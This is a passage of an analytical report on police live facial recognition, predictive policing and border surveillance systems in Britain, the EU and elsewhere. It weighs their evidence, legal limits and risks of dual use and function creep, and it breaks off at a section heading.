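The Metropolitan Police rewrote its rules in September 2024. Officers may now use the cameras at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests that a person eligible for the watchlist will be there. Analysts find crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons 400 metres across and scoring each one by the number, seriousness and frequency of crimes. A hexagon qualifies if its score is in the top quarter for its police district.

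Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that this still left officers too much discretion. Police had stopped Thompson, a community volunteer, near London Bridge in February 2024 because the software mistook him for his brother, who was wanted by the courts over an alleged assault on Thompson. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) records that officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he declined to give fingerprints.

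The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026, finding the policy clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. That finding seems right, but a clear rule can also be very broad. A quarter of the hexagons in each district will always qualify, however little crime there is, and others can qualify because crime there is rising quickly.

The High Court never decided whether live facial recognition cameras are necessary, because the claimants hadn't challenged proportionality. It also stressed that it wasn't judging the merits of the technology. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) adds that the ruling leaves open whether the Metropolitan Police chooses locations in a discriminatory way and whether its policy could cover permanent cameras. The force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, nonetheless called the ruling a victory for public safety and said it confirmed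 that the force "is right" (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*).

### Results as a bare count

The number of violations a police system detects is weak evidence that it works. The June issue of INTERPOL's newsletter *Innovation Snapshots* (2026) describes about 2,000 AI cameras that police in Hanoi use to look for traffic offences, littering and illegal street vending. The cameras reportedly detected more than 19,000 violations in three months.

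That is roughly one violation per camera every nine or ten days. Police units check the images, but the count does not show how many they rejected or how many people they fined by mistake. It combines drivers who ran red lights with people such as a woman selling fruit on the pavement, who may have lost a day's income. It also does not include a figure from before the cameras. If the cameras deterred people, the count should fall over time, so a large number could mean that they work or that people ignore them. INTERPOL says it does not authenticate the information in the newsletter.

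The August issue of INTERPOL's *Innovation Snapshots* (2026) reports that violent crime around Luziânia, in Brazil, fell by 27% in the six months after police connected more than 100 cameras to an AI platform. It gives no figures for similar towns without the platform, so the percentage is hard to interpret. One of its listed sources is a press release from the supplier, Pax, announcing the 27% fall together with $40 million of new investment.

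### Faces scanned per arrest

British police publish the number of faces they scan, so a better calculation is possible. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) cover the London force's first annual report, and South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* has totals for 2025. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes six months of cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, south London. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports on a £320,000 British Transport Police trial at railway stations.

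| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 | About 3,100 |
| London, 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 12 by 10 October | 1,010 | About 3,500 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| Railway stations, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | No arrests |

In Croydon, police made about 2,700 scans for each arrest (470,000 divided by 173). This ratio is a fair measure of how much they scanned uninvolved people per arrest, and it allows comparisons between deployments. It doesn't measure accuracy, because perfect software would give the same ratio if only one passer-by in 2,700 was wanted. It also counts a commuter again every time she passes, and it can't show how serious the offences were or whether officers would have found the same people without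 the scans.

UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* gives the force's preferred figure for Croydon, one arrest every 35 minutes of deployment. With 173 arrests in six months, that implies the cameras ran for only about 100 hours. Of those arrests, 37 were for breaching conditions set by a court, and others were for rape and kidnap.

By June 2026 the cameras in the railway trial had scanned 330,000 faces without one correct alert, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The software may have worked properly if nobody the police wanted passed the cameras, but in that case the police were looking in the wrong place or for the wrong people.

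The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also credits the Croydon pilot with results beyond arrests. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Arresting 173 suspects may have helped, but the ministry, which is responsible for policing, gives no comparison with similar areas. The force chose Croydon partly because its crime rate was high, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

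### Errors and bias

In the first eight months of 2024, about 2% of the London cameras' alerts were false, compared with about 92% for the hypothetical station camera at the start of this report. From 11 September to the end of that year, none of 453 alerts were false. Wanted people are rare, and this kind of rarity makes many fraud scores unreliable, but it matters little when the software wrongly matches only about one face in 300,000.

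These figures still leave out two groups. The first is wanted people who walk past without triggering an alert. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 alerts from 180,000 faces were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, but nobody knows how many people on the watchlist it missed. The second is people whom the software recognises correctly but who have done nothing wrong. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their restrictions. The other 79 count as accurate alerts. Many people would accept those stops, but the police should report them as intrusions.

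Eight of the ten false alerts in the London force's annual report involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. A simple calculation makes the claim about significance doubtful. If 40% of the people scanned were Black, as in the population of Thornton Heath, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 80 times. The result would be unsurprising only if about half the people scanned were Black. The force may have used a different comparison, such as the make-up of its watchlists. A watchlist with many Black men gives every innocent Black man more chances of a false match, even if the software is equally accurate for all faces.

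The laboratory's 2023 study found no statistically significant differences by race or gender at the 0.6 threshold, and nobody challenged that account in the High Court. The laboratory later tested different software, which police use to search stored photographs. At one setting, 0.04% of searches for white people returned a false match, compared with 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Home Office published those results in December 2025 and has since had a replacement tested, which it says is free of bias. Forces can adopt it from 2027.

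Where police put the cameras also affects who gets checked. The London Assembly's *Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* cites research by Garbett, a Green member of the Assembly, showing that over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations. With that pattern, even software that was equally accurate for all racial groups would check Black Londoners more often.

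### Would officers do better without it?

The police have a good argument that less intrusive means would not work as well, because officers are bad at recognising strangers. In a 2014 study by David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. About seven in ten stop and searches in England and Wales end with no further action. An officer who approaches someone because of an alert is much more likely to have the right person than one who relies on a description or a hunch.

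Some of those people are dangerous. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the London report concerned violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that one arrest in Croydon led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. Police had arrested more than 1,400 people through the London system by October 2025, and over 1,000 of them had been charged or cautioned.

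Police can also find missing people this way, although the Home Office lists no such cases among the results from Croydon. The best-known case is in Delhi, where in April 2018 police compared photographs of about 45,000 children in care homes with records of missing children. They reported nearly 3,000 matches in four days. Later that year the force told the city's High Court that its software was about 2% accurate. That rate may be tolerable for this use if staff check each match before handing over a child, but it would be indefensible if officers stopped everyone the software flagged in the street.

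The comparison with stop and search is only persuasive if the cameras replace some searches. Otherwise the police are scanning millions of people in addition to everything they did before. Officers can also visit a suspect's home or workplace, which involves nobody else. Under the London policy, an officer must refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method would achieve the objective, but the force makes that judgement itself. To test whether ordinary methods work as well, the force could split a watchlist at random, use cameras to look for only one half, and compare the arrests per officer-hour.

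The balance also depends on what people stop doing because of surveillance. Carlo says she avoids protests where police use the cameras. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using face recognition to identify and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed activist on the Moscow metro. The judges accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate aim, but found a violation because using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester wasn't necessary in a democratic society.

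### The proposed British law

Britain has no statute specifically on police face recognition. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November after a public consultation, the government promises one that would also cover other public bodies. It plans a single oversight body, a legal code of practice and mandatory independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The new body could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology.

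Forces would be able to use face recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This is a weak limit, because somebody on a long watchlist could be present in almost any town centre. In 2020 the Court of Appeal suggested that a proper rule might, for example, require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist will be there.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, monitors police use of biometrics and cameras. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured, which is the main question the High Court had left undecided. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. Meanwhile, it has paid £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, and the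 Metropolitan Police plans to have static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

### Predictive policing

Some police software forecasts crime, either by marking small areas on a map or by scoring individuals. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that at least 33 British forces had used such tools, 32 to forecast crime by place and 11 to score people. Amnesty argued that the forecasts repeatedly send officers to poor neighbourhoods and to those with many Black and minority ethnic residents, and it called for a ban. Amnesty had much better evidence on which communities the tools target than on how often the forecasts are wrong.

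The aim is again easy to accept, so the doubts are about whether the forecasts work. The feedback loop between patrols and arrest records makes this hard to measure. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but past patrols recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If the software sends every patrol to the district with more records, and the patrols record 50 offences a month, the totals will be 110 and 40 after one month and 160 and 40 after two. If it divides patrols 60 to 40, the records will tend to stay at that ratio and won't show that the districts are alike. An evaluator who checks the forecasts against new records will find them accurate, even though the districts have the same amount of drug dealing.

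The loop is weaker for burglary or car theft, which victims report wherever the patrols are, but the forecasts can still be poor. In 2023 The Markup, an American news outlet that investigates technology, checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that the police later recorded in the predicted category, a success rate below 0.5%. Patrols could in theory have deterred the predicted crimes, but officers told The Markup that they had hardly used the software.

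Any small area has little crime on a given day, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the maps are useless. The better test is whether the software outperforms the alternative. George Mohler and colleagues published such a test from Los Angeles in 2015. Each day they chose at random whether patrols in three police divisions got a map from an algorithm or from a crime analyst. In the study's forecasting comparisons, the algorithm's maps captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'. Patrols that followed the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect.

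The Los Angeles trial is real evidence of a benefit, but several of the researchers had a stake in PredPol, the company that later became Geolitica. A trial of another system in Shreveport, Louisiana, by the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant fall in property crime. A later analysis of the Los Angeles data found that arrests had the same racial make-up on days when the algorithm directed patrols as on days when analysts did. This is reassuring about the algorithm, but it doesn't show whether the analysts' patrols were fair.

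Taken together, the trials provide some evidence that place forecasts serve their purpose, at least for crimes that victims report. A simple map of last year's burglaries would be cheaper, so a force should have to show that its software does better. The balance is worse for scores given to named people. Developers on a British project to predict who would commit serious gun or knife violence claimed accuracy of up to 75% until they found a coding error. The corrected figure was below 20%, and they abandoned the tool in 2020 before police used it. If they had missed the error, officers might have watched or visited several harmless people for each one who would go on to use a weapon.

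### What EU law bans

The EU AI Act settles some of these questions in advance, so a police force can't decide them by weighing necessity and proportionality itself. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and the postponement of the duties for high-risk systems doesn't affect them.

| Banned police use | What police may still do |
|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime; forecast crime by place |
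| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build a face-recognition database | Search photographs that they hold lawfully |
| Using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation | Label or filter biometric datasets that they acquired lawfully |
| Live facial recognition in public places | Use it where strictly necessary for three listed purposes |

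The three purposes are to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation and for missing people; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. The police must then assess the impact on fundamental rights beforehand and get permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without permission but must apply for it within 24 hours.

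The word "solely" weakens the EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime. A force that adds one old arrest to a profile can argue that the prediction no longer rests on the profile alone, and a court would have to decide whether that arrest is the kind of fact the Act means. The Act's limits on live facial recognition are stricter than Britain's. London officers can put people on a hotspot watchlist for theft, fraud, criminal damage or immigration offences, most of which would fall outside the EU's list. Under the EU rules, police could have used the Croydon cameras to look for the suspects in rape and kidnap cases, but probably not for most of the 37 people they arrested for breaching court conditions.

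## Border systems, dual use and function creep

Much border technology helps the people it records. People on a sinking boat want to be found, and refugees usually have to register before an aid agency can feed them. But a boat's position is just as useful to a coast guard that wants to turn the boat back, and police may want a refugee register as much as aid workers do. Critics describe such systems as "dual use" or complain of "function creep", often without separating the two problems, which call for different remedies.

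### Dual use in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". The definition includes anything that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A company needs an authorisation to export any of the roughly 1,800 items on the EU's control list. It may also need one for an unlisted item, for example if the authorities tell it that the item may be meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

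Some border equipment clearly fits this definition. The Associated Press's *As Europe readies tougher migration measures, a Greek island sees illegal crossings* (2026) describes an Israeli-built Heron 2 drone that scans the sea between Libya and Crete and can detect activity below deck. Air forces also use Heron drones for military reconnaissance.

The 2021 regulation also introduced a largely non-military category, cyber-surveillance items, which are dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs an authorisation even for an unlisted item of this kind once the authorities warn that it may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the exporter's own checks show that the buyer intends such a use, it must notify the authorities.

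The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) make the category narrower than it sounds:

- Covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's design, though it needn't be the only possible use.
- Cameras that film people in public places don't count, however sharp the picture.
- Face recognition doesn't count automatically, but it may if it can analyse stored video and its makers designed it for covert surveillance.
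- A complete system that joins cameras to AI could potentially count, although the cameras alone don't.
- An exporter is "aware" of a harmful use only if it has positive knowledge of it. A theoretical risk isn't enough.

A company that sells a railway-station camera system to a foreign police force could therefore argue that it designed the system to find missing children and knows of no other intended use. Intent is also hard to prove for other technologies. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the example of deep packet inspection, which examines the content of internet traffic. Network engineers use it to stop attacks, and some surveillance tools depend on it.

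EU governments seldom refuse a licence to export cyber-surveillance items. In 2024 they received 320 applications, granted 293 authorisations and issued 13 denials, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). The low refusal rate could mean that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) attributes it instead to the fact that governments only have to "consider" the buyer's human rights record. The campaign group sent freedom-of-information requests to all 27 member states and found exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. It also argues that the Commission publishes too little for anyone to judge whether the controls work. The Commission has since launched an evaluation of the whole regulation, which it announced in *Report highlights EU's continued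 efforts* (2026).

The EU's dual-use rules mainly govern exports. They don't restrict what a border agency inside the EU does with its own drone or database, so a dual-use system can fall outside them entirely.

### Capability, misuse, repurposing and creep

A system like the railway-station cameras is dual-use in the wider sense from the day someone builds it, even if nobody ever uses it harmfully. The other terms in the table describe what people later do with a system.

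| Term | Meaning | Example at an airport passport gate |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use (wider sense) | The system could serve a harmful purpose as well as a beneficial one | The face-matching software would work equally well on photographs of dissidents |
| Misuse | Someone breaks the rules for using the system | An officer looks up his former wife's travel |
| Repurposing | People with the authority to do so openly adopt a new purpose | Parliament lets the police search the gate's photographs |
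| Function creep | Use spreads beyond the declared purpose, often in steps that each look minor | Staff keep photographs for testing, then check them for expired visas, then start answering police requests |

Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like more of the same, but together the steps produce a different activity. The change is contestable because people should have had a chance to argue about it and usually didn't.

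In an essay on the AI Now Institute's website, Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as an exception. Kornweitz argues that the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so their owners should expect repurposing and the rights infringements that may follow. This is compatible with Koops's account, which describes what kind of change function creep is, while Kornweitz makes a claim about how common it is. If Kornweitz is right, owners cannot credibly excuse repurposing by saying they could not have foreseen it.

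The categories overlap, because a series of open decisions by parliament can add up to function creep, but they still help in choosing a remedy. Access logs and discipline can deal with an officer who misuses a system, and voters and courts can challenge a new law. Function creep is harder to stop because someone has to notice it first. Removing a capability requires changing the system's design.

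### What makes a system easy to turn

The most obvious risk is that a system with a general capability can easily be repurposed. The station cameras would need only a new list of photographs to find demonstrators, while the smartphone attachment that detects malaria parasites, one of ITU's selected projects, would need years of new engineering to be useful to police.

Retaining data makes the change even easier. If a border post keeps travellers' photographs for 15 years instead of deleting them after each crossing, future officials can search them with software that doesn't exist yet. Sharing a database between agencies also makes the change easier. Connecting the first outside agency may take a law and a large contract, but connecting the next may take only a few user accounts.

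Contractors with other customers also lower the cost of repurposing a system. A supplier that serves both airports and police forces has already built the police version, and an agency can buy it as an upgrade. China Mobile advertises this kind of reuse for its camera platform, which it plans to extend from forests to public safety.

A stated purpose can be too vague to limit how data is used. If a ministry collects data for "security" or "migration management", its lawyers can fit almost any later use under that purpose, and nobody has to ask permission.

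### Rescue flights and interceptions at sea

Frontex, the EU's border agency, charters planes and drones to watch the Mediterranean. In November 2025 it also began joint flights with Cabo Verde, off West Africa. Frontex (2026) says these flights aim to tackle cross-border crime and save lives at sea. Of the two aims, rescue makes the better demonstration. In July 2026, Frontex and the Italian Coast Guard showed senior officials a new ship-based drone, which found a small inflatable boat in a simulated rescue.

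When an aircraft sights migrants in distress, Frontex informs the rescue coordination centres of the surrounding countries, including Libya's since 2018. *Frontex shared coordinates with Libyan coastguard over 2,000 times, investigation finds* (The Shift, 2024) reports on a leaked letter in which the agency's director mentions about 2,200 emails with boat positions sent to the Libyan centre since January 2021. Libya's coast guard takes the people it picks up back to Libya, where migrants face torture and slavery. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that Italy had broken the law by returning people there on its own ships.

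The best evidence on what follows a sighting is from 2021, when Frontex recorded 433 detections from the air, involving 22,696 people, according to Human Rights Watch. Frontex radios all nearby ships only when it thinks lives are at immediate risk. It issued 21 of these mayday alerts between January 2020 and April 2022, or about nine a year. Border Forensics' *Airborne Complicity* (2022), a joint investigation with Human Rights Watch, found that Libyan forces captured 32,400 people at sea in 2021, almost a third of them because of Frontex's aerial surveillance. That is about 10,000 people. If the two counts are comparable, it is a little under half of those on the boats Frontex saw.

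Border Forensics also found that Libyan forces intercepted more boats on days when Frontex flew more hours, while the death rate showed no correlation with flight time. This evidence is weaker because the flights may not explain the whole pattern. In calm weather more boats leave, aircraft fly longer and patrols catch more people. Deaths at sea are also poorly recorded, which makes it hard to tell whether the flights saved lives.

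The investigators reconstructed the events of 30 July 2021 in detail. Frontex's database shows that its aircraft detected five boats that day, and Libyan forces intercepted all five. The rescue ship Sea-Watch 3 was close enough to witness one of the interceptions, inside Malta's search-and-rescue area, but had received no alert. Sea-Watch, the charity that runs the ship, sued for Frontex's records. In April 2024 the EU's General Court let the agency keep them secret (Human Rights Watch, *EU Misses Opportunity*, 2024).

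A later dispute is about which details rescuers receive. *Frontex withholds details about people in distress* (2026) reports two cases in July 2025 in which the radio call gave a boat's position but not its course or speed, even after a Sea-Watch aircraft asked for them. Libyan forces reached both boats before the charities' ships did. After three hours, a boat travelling at 5 knots could be anywhere within 28 kilometres of its reported position, leaving about 2,400 square kilometres to search. Frontex replied that course and speed aren't part of the standard information in a mayday call, but it had told a member of the European Parliament that its calls always include them when available. It doesn't record its radio traffic, so nobody can check what it knew.

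Frontex has a serious defence for telling Libya about boats in danger. Its director, Hans Leijtens, told reporters that the agency is legally obliged to do so, according to Arab News' *EU's border agency has a duty to inform Libya's coast guard*. If it stayed silent and no other ship was near, people could drown. At least 1,430 people died or went missing in the Mediterranean in the first half of 2026. But when the European Ombudsman criticised the agency's part in rescues, Nordot quotes Leijtens as replying, "We are not the European Search and Rescue Agency." That describes its mandate fairly, and it should make readers cautious about publicity that leads with rescue.

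In the annual report for 2025 (Frontex, 2026), Frontex's own Fundamental Rights Officer calls the deployment of aircraft to support rescues "critically important" for saving lives, but raises serious concern about sharing sightings with countries accused of serious abuses. The officer has also proposed passing sightings to charities' ships nearby. Charities now say they receive more alerts from Frontex, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Search and rescue operations in the Central Mediterranean and fundamental rights* (2026). Interceptions by Libya still rose from 21,800 in 2024 to 27,000 in 2025. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Migration and Fundamental Rights Bulletin* (2026) reports 9,934 from January to mid-June 2026.

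The flights served law enforcement as well as rescue from the start, so "function creep" is the wrong term. The same position report serves both purposes, and what happens to the people on the boat depends on who reaches them first. That was foreseeable once Libya's centre became a recipient. The courts have offered little help so far. In *S.S. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights declared a complaint about a Libyan operation inadmissible because Italy hadn't controlled the Libyan crew.

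### Eurodac's expanding purposes

Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, opened in January 2003 to help decide which country should handle an asylum claim. If someone applied in Germany and had already given fingerprints in Italy, a match showed that Italy might be responsible. The database also held fingerprints of people caught crossing the border irregularly, because the country of first entry could also be responsible.

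In 2013 legislators gave police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, permission to search Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, from July 2015. Police may search it only in cases of terrorism or other serious crime, and only after trying other databases. The European Data Protection Supervisor had objected that already having the data was no reason to use them for such a different purpose. The database makes asylum seekers easier for police to trace than most EU citizens, whose fingerprints aren't in any comparable EU-wide system.

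The current regulation, which has applied since June 2026, goes much further. States must now collect face images, names and identity document details as well as fingerprints, starting at age six instead of 14. They keep the data of irregular entrants for five years instead of 18 months. The regulation's title now includes identifying people who are in the EU illegally, alongside asylum and police searches. Legislators justified the lower age partly as a way to protect children, for example by tracing their families. That aim is reasonable, but the lower age also adds years of records on people first fingerprinted as young as six.

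Each expansion of Eurodac was an open decision by elected legislators, so each counts as repurposing. Together, though, they fit Koops's definition of function creep fairly well, because a tool for allocating asylum claims has become a general database for migration control. This was foreseeable in 2003 because the system stored fingerprints centrally and kept those of asylum applicants for ten years, long after most states had settled which of them was responsible for a claim.

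Defenders can fairly say that the safeguards for police searches have held, but people can't object to a purpose that nobody explains to them. In 2025 the Fundamental Rights Officer's monitors found gaps in what migrants in Italy and Spain learned about why officers were taking their fingerprints and what would happen to the data.

### iBorderCtrl and its secret documents

iBorderCtrl was a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million from the EU. Its declared purpose was to speed up checks on non-EU travellers at land borders. Volunteers in the trials, which took place in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, answered an animated border guard's questions in front of a webcam. Software then looked for tiny facial movements that its developers associated with lying, and a border guard would have used the resulting risk score to decide how closely to check the traveller.

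An early test on about 30 people put the accuracy at roughly 75%. Even if that held for real travellers, the software would be nearly useless for finding liars when few people lie. If 100 of every 100,000 travellers lied, it would flag 75 of them along with 24,975 honest people, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's ethical and legal assessments. The EU agency that funded the research refused most of the request, and he sued in 2019. In December 2021 the General Court ruled that the agency couldn't withhold everything, but could withhold documents about the project's own technology to protect the companies' commercial interests. The court thought publishing results after the project would be enough for public debate. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023.

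No border force adopted the tool, so this is dual use in the wider sense without any function creep. But software that claims to detect lies about a hotel booking could just as well be used to question an asylum seeker about torture. The EU AI Act classes lie detectors for border control as high-risk but does not ban them, so an authority could still deploy something similar. The court's reasoning about timing therefore seems weak, because the best time to argue about such a capability is before anyone has paid for it.

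### Cameras and fingerprints in Greek camps

Greece opened a new type of closed camp for asylum seekers on the island of Samos in September 2021 and later opened others. The migration ministry presented two systems in the camps, Centaur and Hyperion, as protection for residents and staff. Centaur combines cameras, drones and fence alarms with software that analyses movement, and sends alerts and pictures to a control room in Athens. Hyperion checks fingerprints and identity cards at the gates and tracks what residents receive.

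The Greek data protection authority investigated after civil society groups complained. In April 2024 it fined the ministry €175,000, a large sum for a Greek public body, and gave it three months to comply with the law. The authority found that the ministry's impact assessments were seriously incomplete and that the ministry had cooperated poorly. Data protection law remains the main check on the two systems until the AI Act's high-risk duties start.

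The purpose of Centaur and Hyperion was too loosely defined for anyone to say exactly when it changed. Safety is a real need in a crowded camp, and cameras can help guards stop a fight, but a gate that recognises each resident also makes it easy to keep residents in. In July 2024 Amnesty International reported that the authorities on Samos were unlawfully detaining new arrivals by forbidding them to leave the camp, sometimes for weeks. Anyone who read the specification could have foreseen this use, because controlling who goes out was one of Hyperion's functions from the beginning.

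### The Rohingya refugee register

Starting in August 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh to escape killings by Myanmar's army. From 2018, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them. Each refugee received a "smart card" that gave access to aid and services. The registration was also meant to document that the refugees came from Myanmar, so that they could one day return.

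In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the names, photographs, thumbprints and other details of at least 830,000 refugees. It interviewed 24 refugees. Nearly all said that staff had told them the data were for aid and had not asked whether they could be shared with Myanmar. Their receipts recorded their consent in English, which only three of them could read. Some learned that their data had been shared only after Myanmar had cleared them for return, and went into hiding in other camps for fear of being sent back.

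UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said that its staff had counselled each family, asked separately for consent to share data with Myanmar, and explained that refusing wouldn't affect the card or the aid. It also pointed out that refugees have a right to go home. Critics usually give this point too little weight. Myanmar denies most Rohingya citizenship, so proof that they lived there may be the only thing that gets them back in.

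The interviews and the agency's account are hard to reconcile, and 24 people are a small sample of more than 800,000. But the setting makes free consent doubtful even if staff followed the script. A family that has just lost everything will probably agree to whatever the person handing out the aid card asks. The sharing was foreseeable, because officials had planned it. Refugees foresaw it too, and many went on strike in November 2018, partly because they feared the data would reach Myanmar.

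By UNHCR's account this was not function creep, because the second purpose existed from the start. That distinction is meaningless to a refugee who heard only about the first purpose. The data are still in use. In April 2025 Myanmar said it had confirmed 180,000 people on Bangladesh's lists as eligible to return, although no organised return had yet succeeded.

### From the airport gate to the pavement

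US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed its face-matching service to confirm that the person boarding a plane is the person on the passport. At the gate, the service compares each passenger with photographs of the people booked on that flight. CBP says that US citizens can ask for a manual check instead, and that it deletes their photographs within 12 hours.

Since May 2025, immigration agents have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to do the same kind of matching inside the country. Agents point a phone at someone in the street, and the app searches government photographs, including CBP's border records. The news site 404 Media, which first revealed the app, obtained an internal document showing that people can't refuse a scan and that the government may keep the pictures for 15 years, including those of US citizens. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland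 Security over its immigration operations there, alleging that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

This is the clearest function creep among the border cases. Congress had asked for a system to record who enters and leaves the country, and it never voted to extend face matching to the street. Errors are also more likely and more serious there. The software compares a face with millions of photographs, instead of those of the few hundred passengers at a gate, and a longer list produces more false matches, as the London police tests showed. A failed match at a gate leads to someone checking a passport, but a false match in the street may lead to detention.

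The change was foreseeable once CBP kept a large central collection of photographs that software could search remotely. ICE started using the app before it had finished testing it, which weakens the government's best argument: immigration agents already have the power to ask people about their status, and a quick check could clear a citizen in seconds.

### Whether a good purpose protects anyone

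A humanitarian purpose doesn't change what others can do with a system or its data, although agencies often cite that purpose in answer to worries about dual use. The purpose belongs to the people who run the system now, while the capability and the data remain when those people leave or hand over a copy. UNHCR can sincerely want to feed refugees, but it can't control what Myanmar does with a list received from Bangladesh. Similarly, a Frontex pilot may hope that a rescue ship arrives first, but that hope doesn't limit what recipients of the pilot's information can do with it.

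The argument establishes only that an agency is still responsible for later uses of its data that it could have foreseen, however good its reasons for collecting the data. A declared purpose does offer some protection when a law turns it into a limit, as Eurodac's conditions on police searches do. Humanitarian benefits also matter. Grounding Frontex's aircraft would stop the reports to Libya, but some people would probably drown as a result.

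Engineers and officials rightly object that almost everything is dual use. A spreadsheet can hold a vaccination list or a deportation list. If the term applies to spreadsheets, calling a border database dual use gives no reason to build it, change it or ban it. Similarly, a theoretical risk does not count under the EU's guidelines for exporters.

But harmful uses differ in how much work they take and in whether anyone is likely to want them. Turning a spreadsheet into a deportation list means collecting the names first. With a central database of migrants' faces, the state has already done that part. Agencies could also have chosen narrower designs that would still have served most of the declared purpose, though each has a cost:

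| System | A narrower design | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frontex flights | Send each distress position, with course and speed, to all nearby ships as well as to rescue centres | More ships might respond to the same call, which Frontex says can confuse rescuers |
| Eurodac | Delete fingerprints once a state has accepted and decided the claim | States couldn't easily detect a second application years later |
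| Greek camps | Use fence alarms and cards without fingerprints | Guards would notice fights later, and residents could swap cards |
| Rohingya register | Register people for aid first, and ask about return in a separate interview | Staff would have to interview hundreds of thousands of people twice |
| US face matching | Compare travellers only with the passenger list, then delete the photographs | Agents couldn't use the pictures to identify people elsewhere |

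Some of these burdens may be too great. Bangladesh had to register a huge number of people quickly, and a second round of interviews would have taken months. In the American case, though, the supposed burden is giving up the new use. If the declared purpose was only to check people at the border, the agency would lose nothing it had asked for. In any case, the proportionality test that courts apply to the police would require a separate justification for each new use, and the original purpose can't supply it.

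## Whether the label itself hides the risk

A good purpose doesn't limit what later users can do with a system. Critics of public-benefit labels go further and argue that advertising the purpose makes people less likely to look at anything else. If so, a badge such as "AI for Good" does harm of its own, on top of any harm the system does. The argument runs like this:

1. Agencies and awarding bodies give out labels on the strength of a system's stated purpose.
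2. Harm to rights depends on matters that the purpose doesn't settle: the data, the people targeted, the threshold, who has access, and what a wronged person can do about it.
3. Officials, funders, journalists or the public check labelled systems less, or accept them more readily.
4. So the risks of labelled systems go unexamined.

Premises 1 and 2 would show only that labels are uninformative, which does no harm if people ignore them. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, the claim about how people react, which has the least evidence of the three.

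### What a stated purpose leaves open

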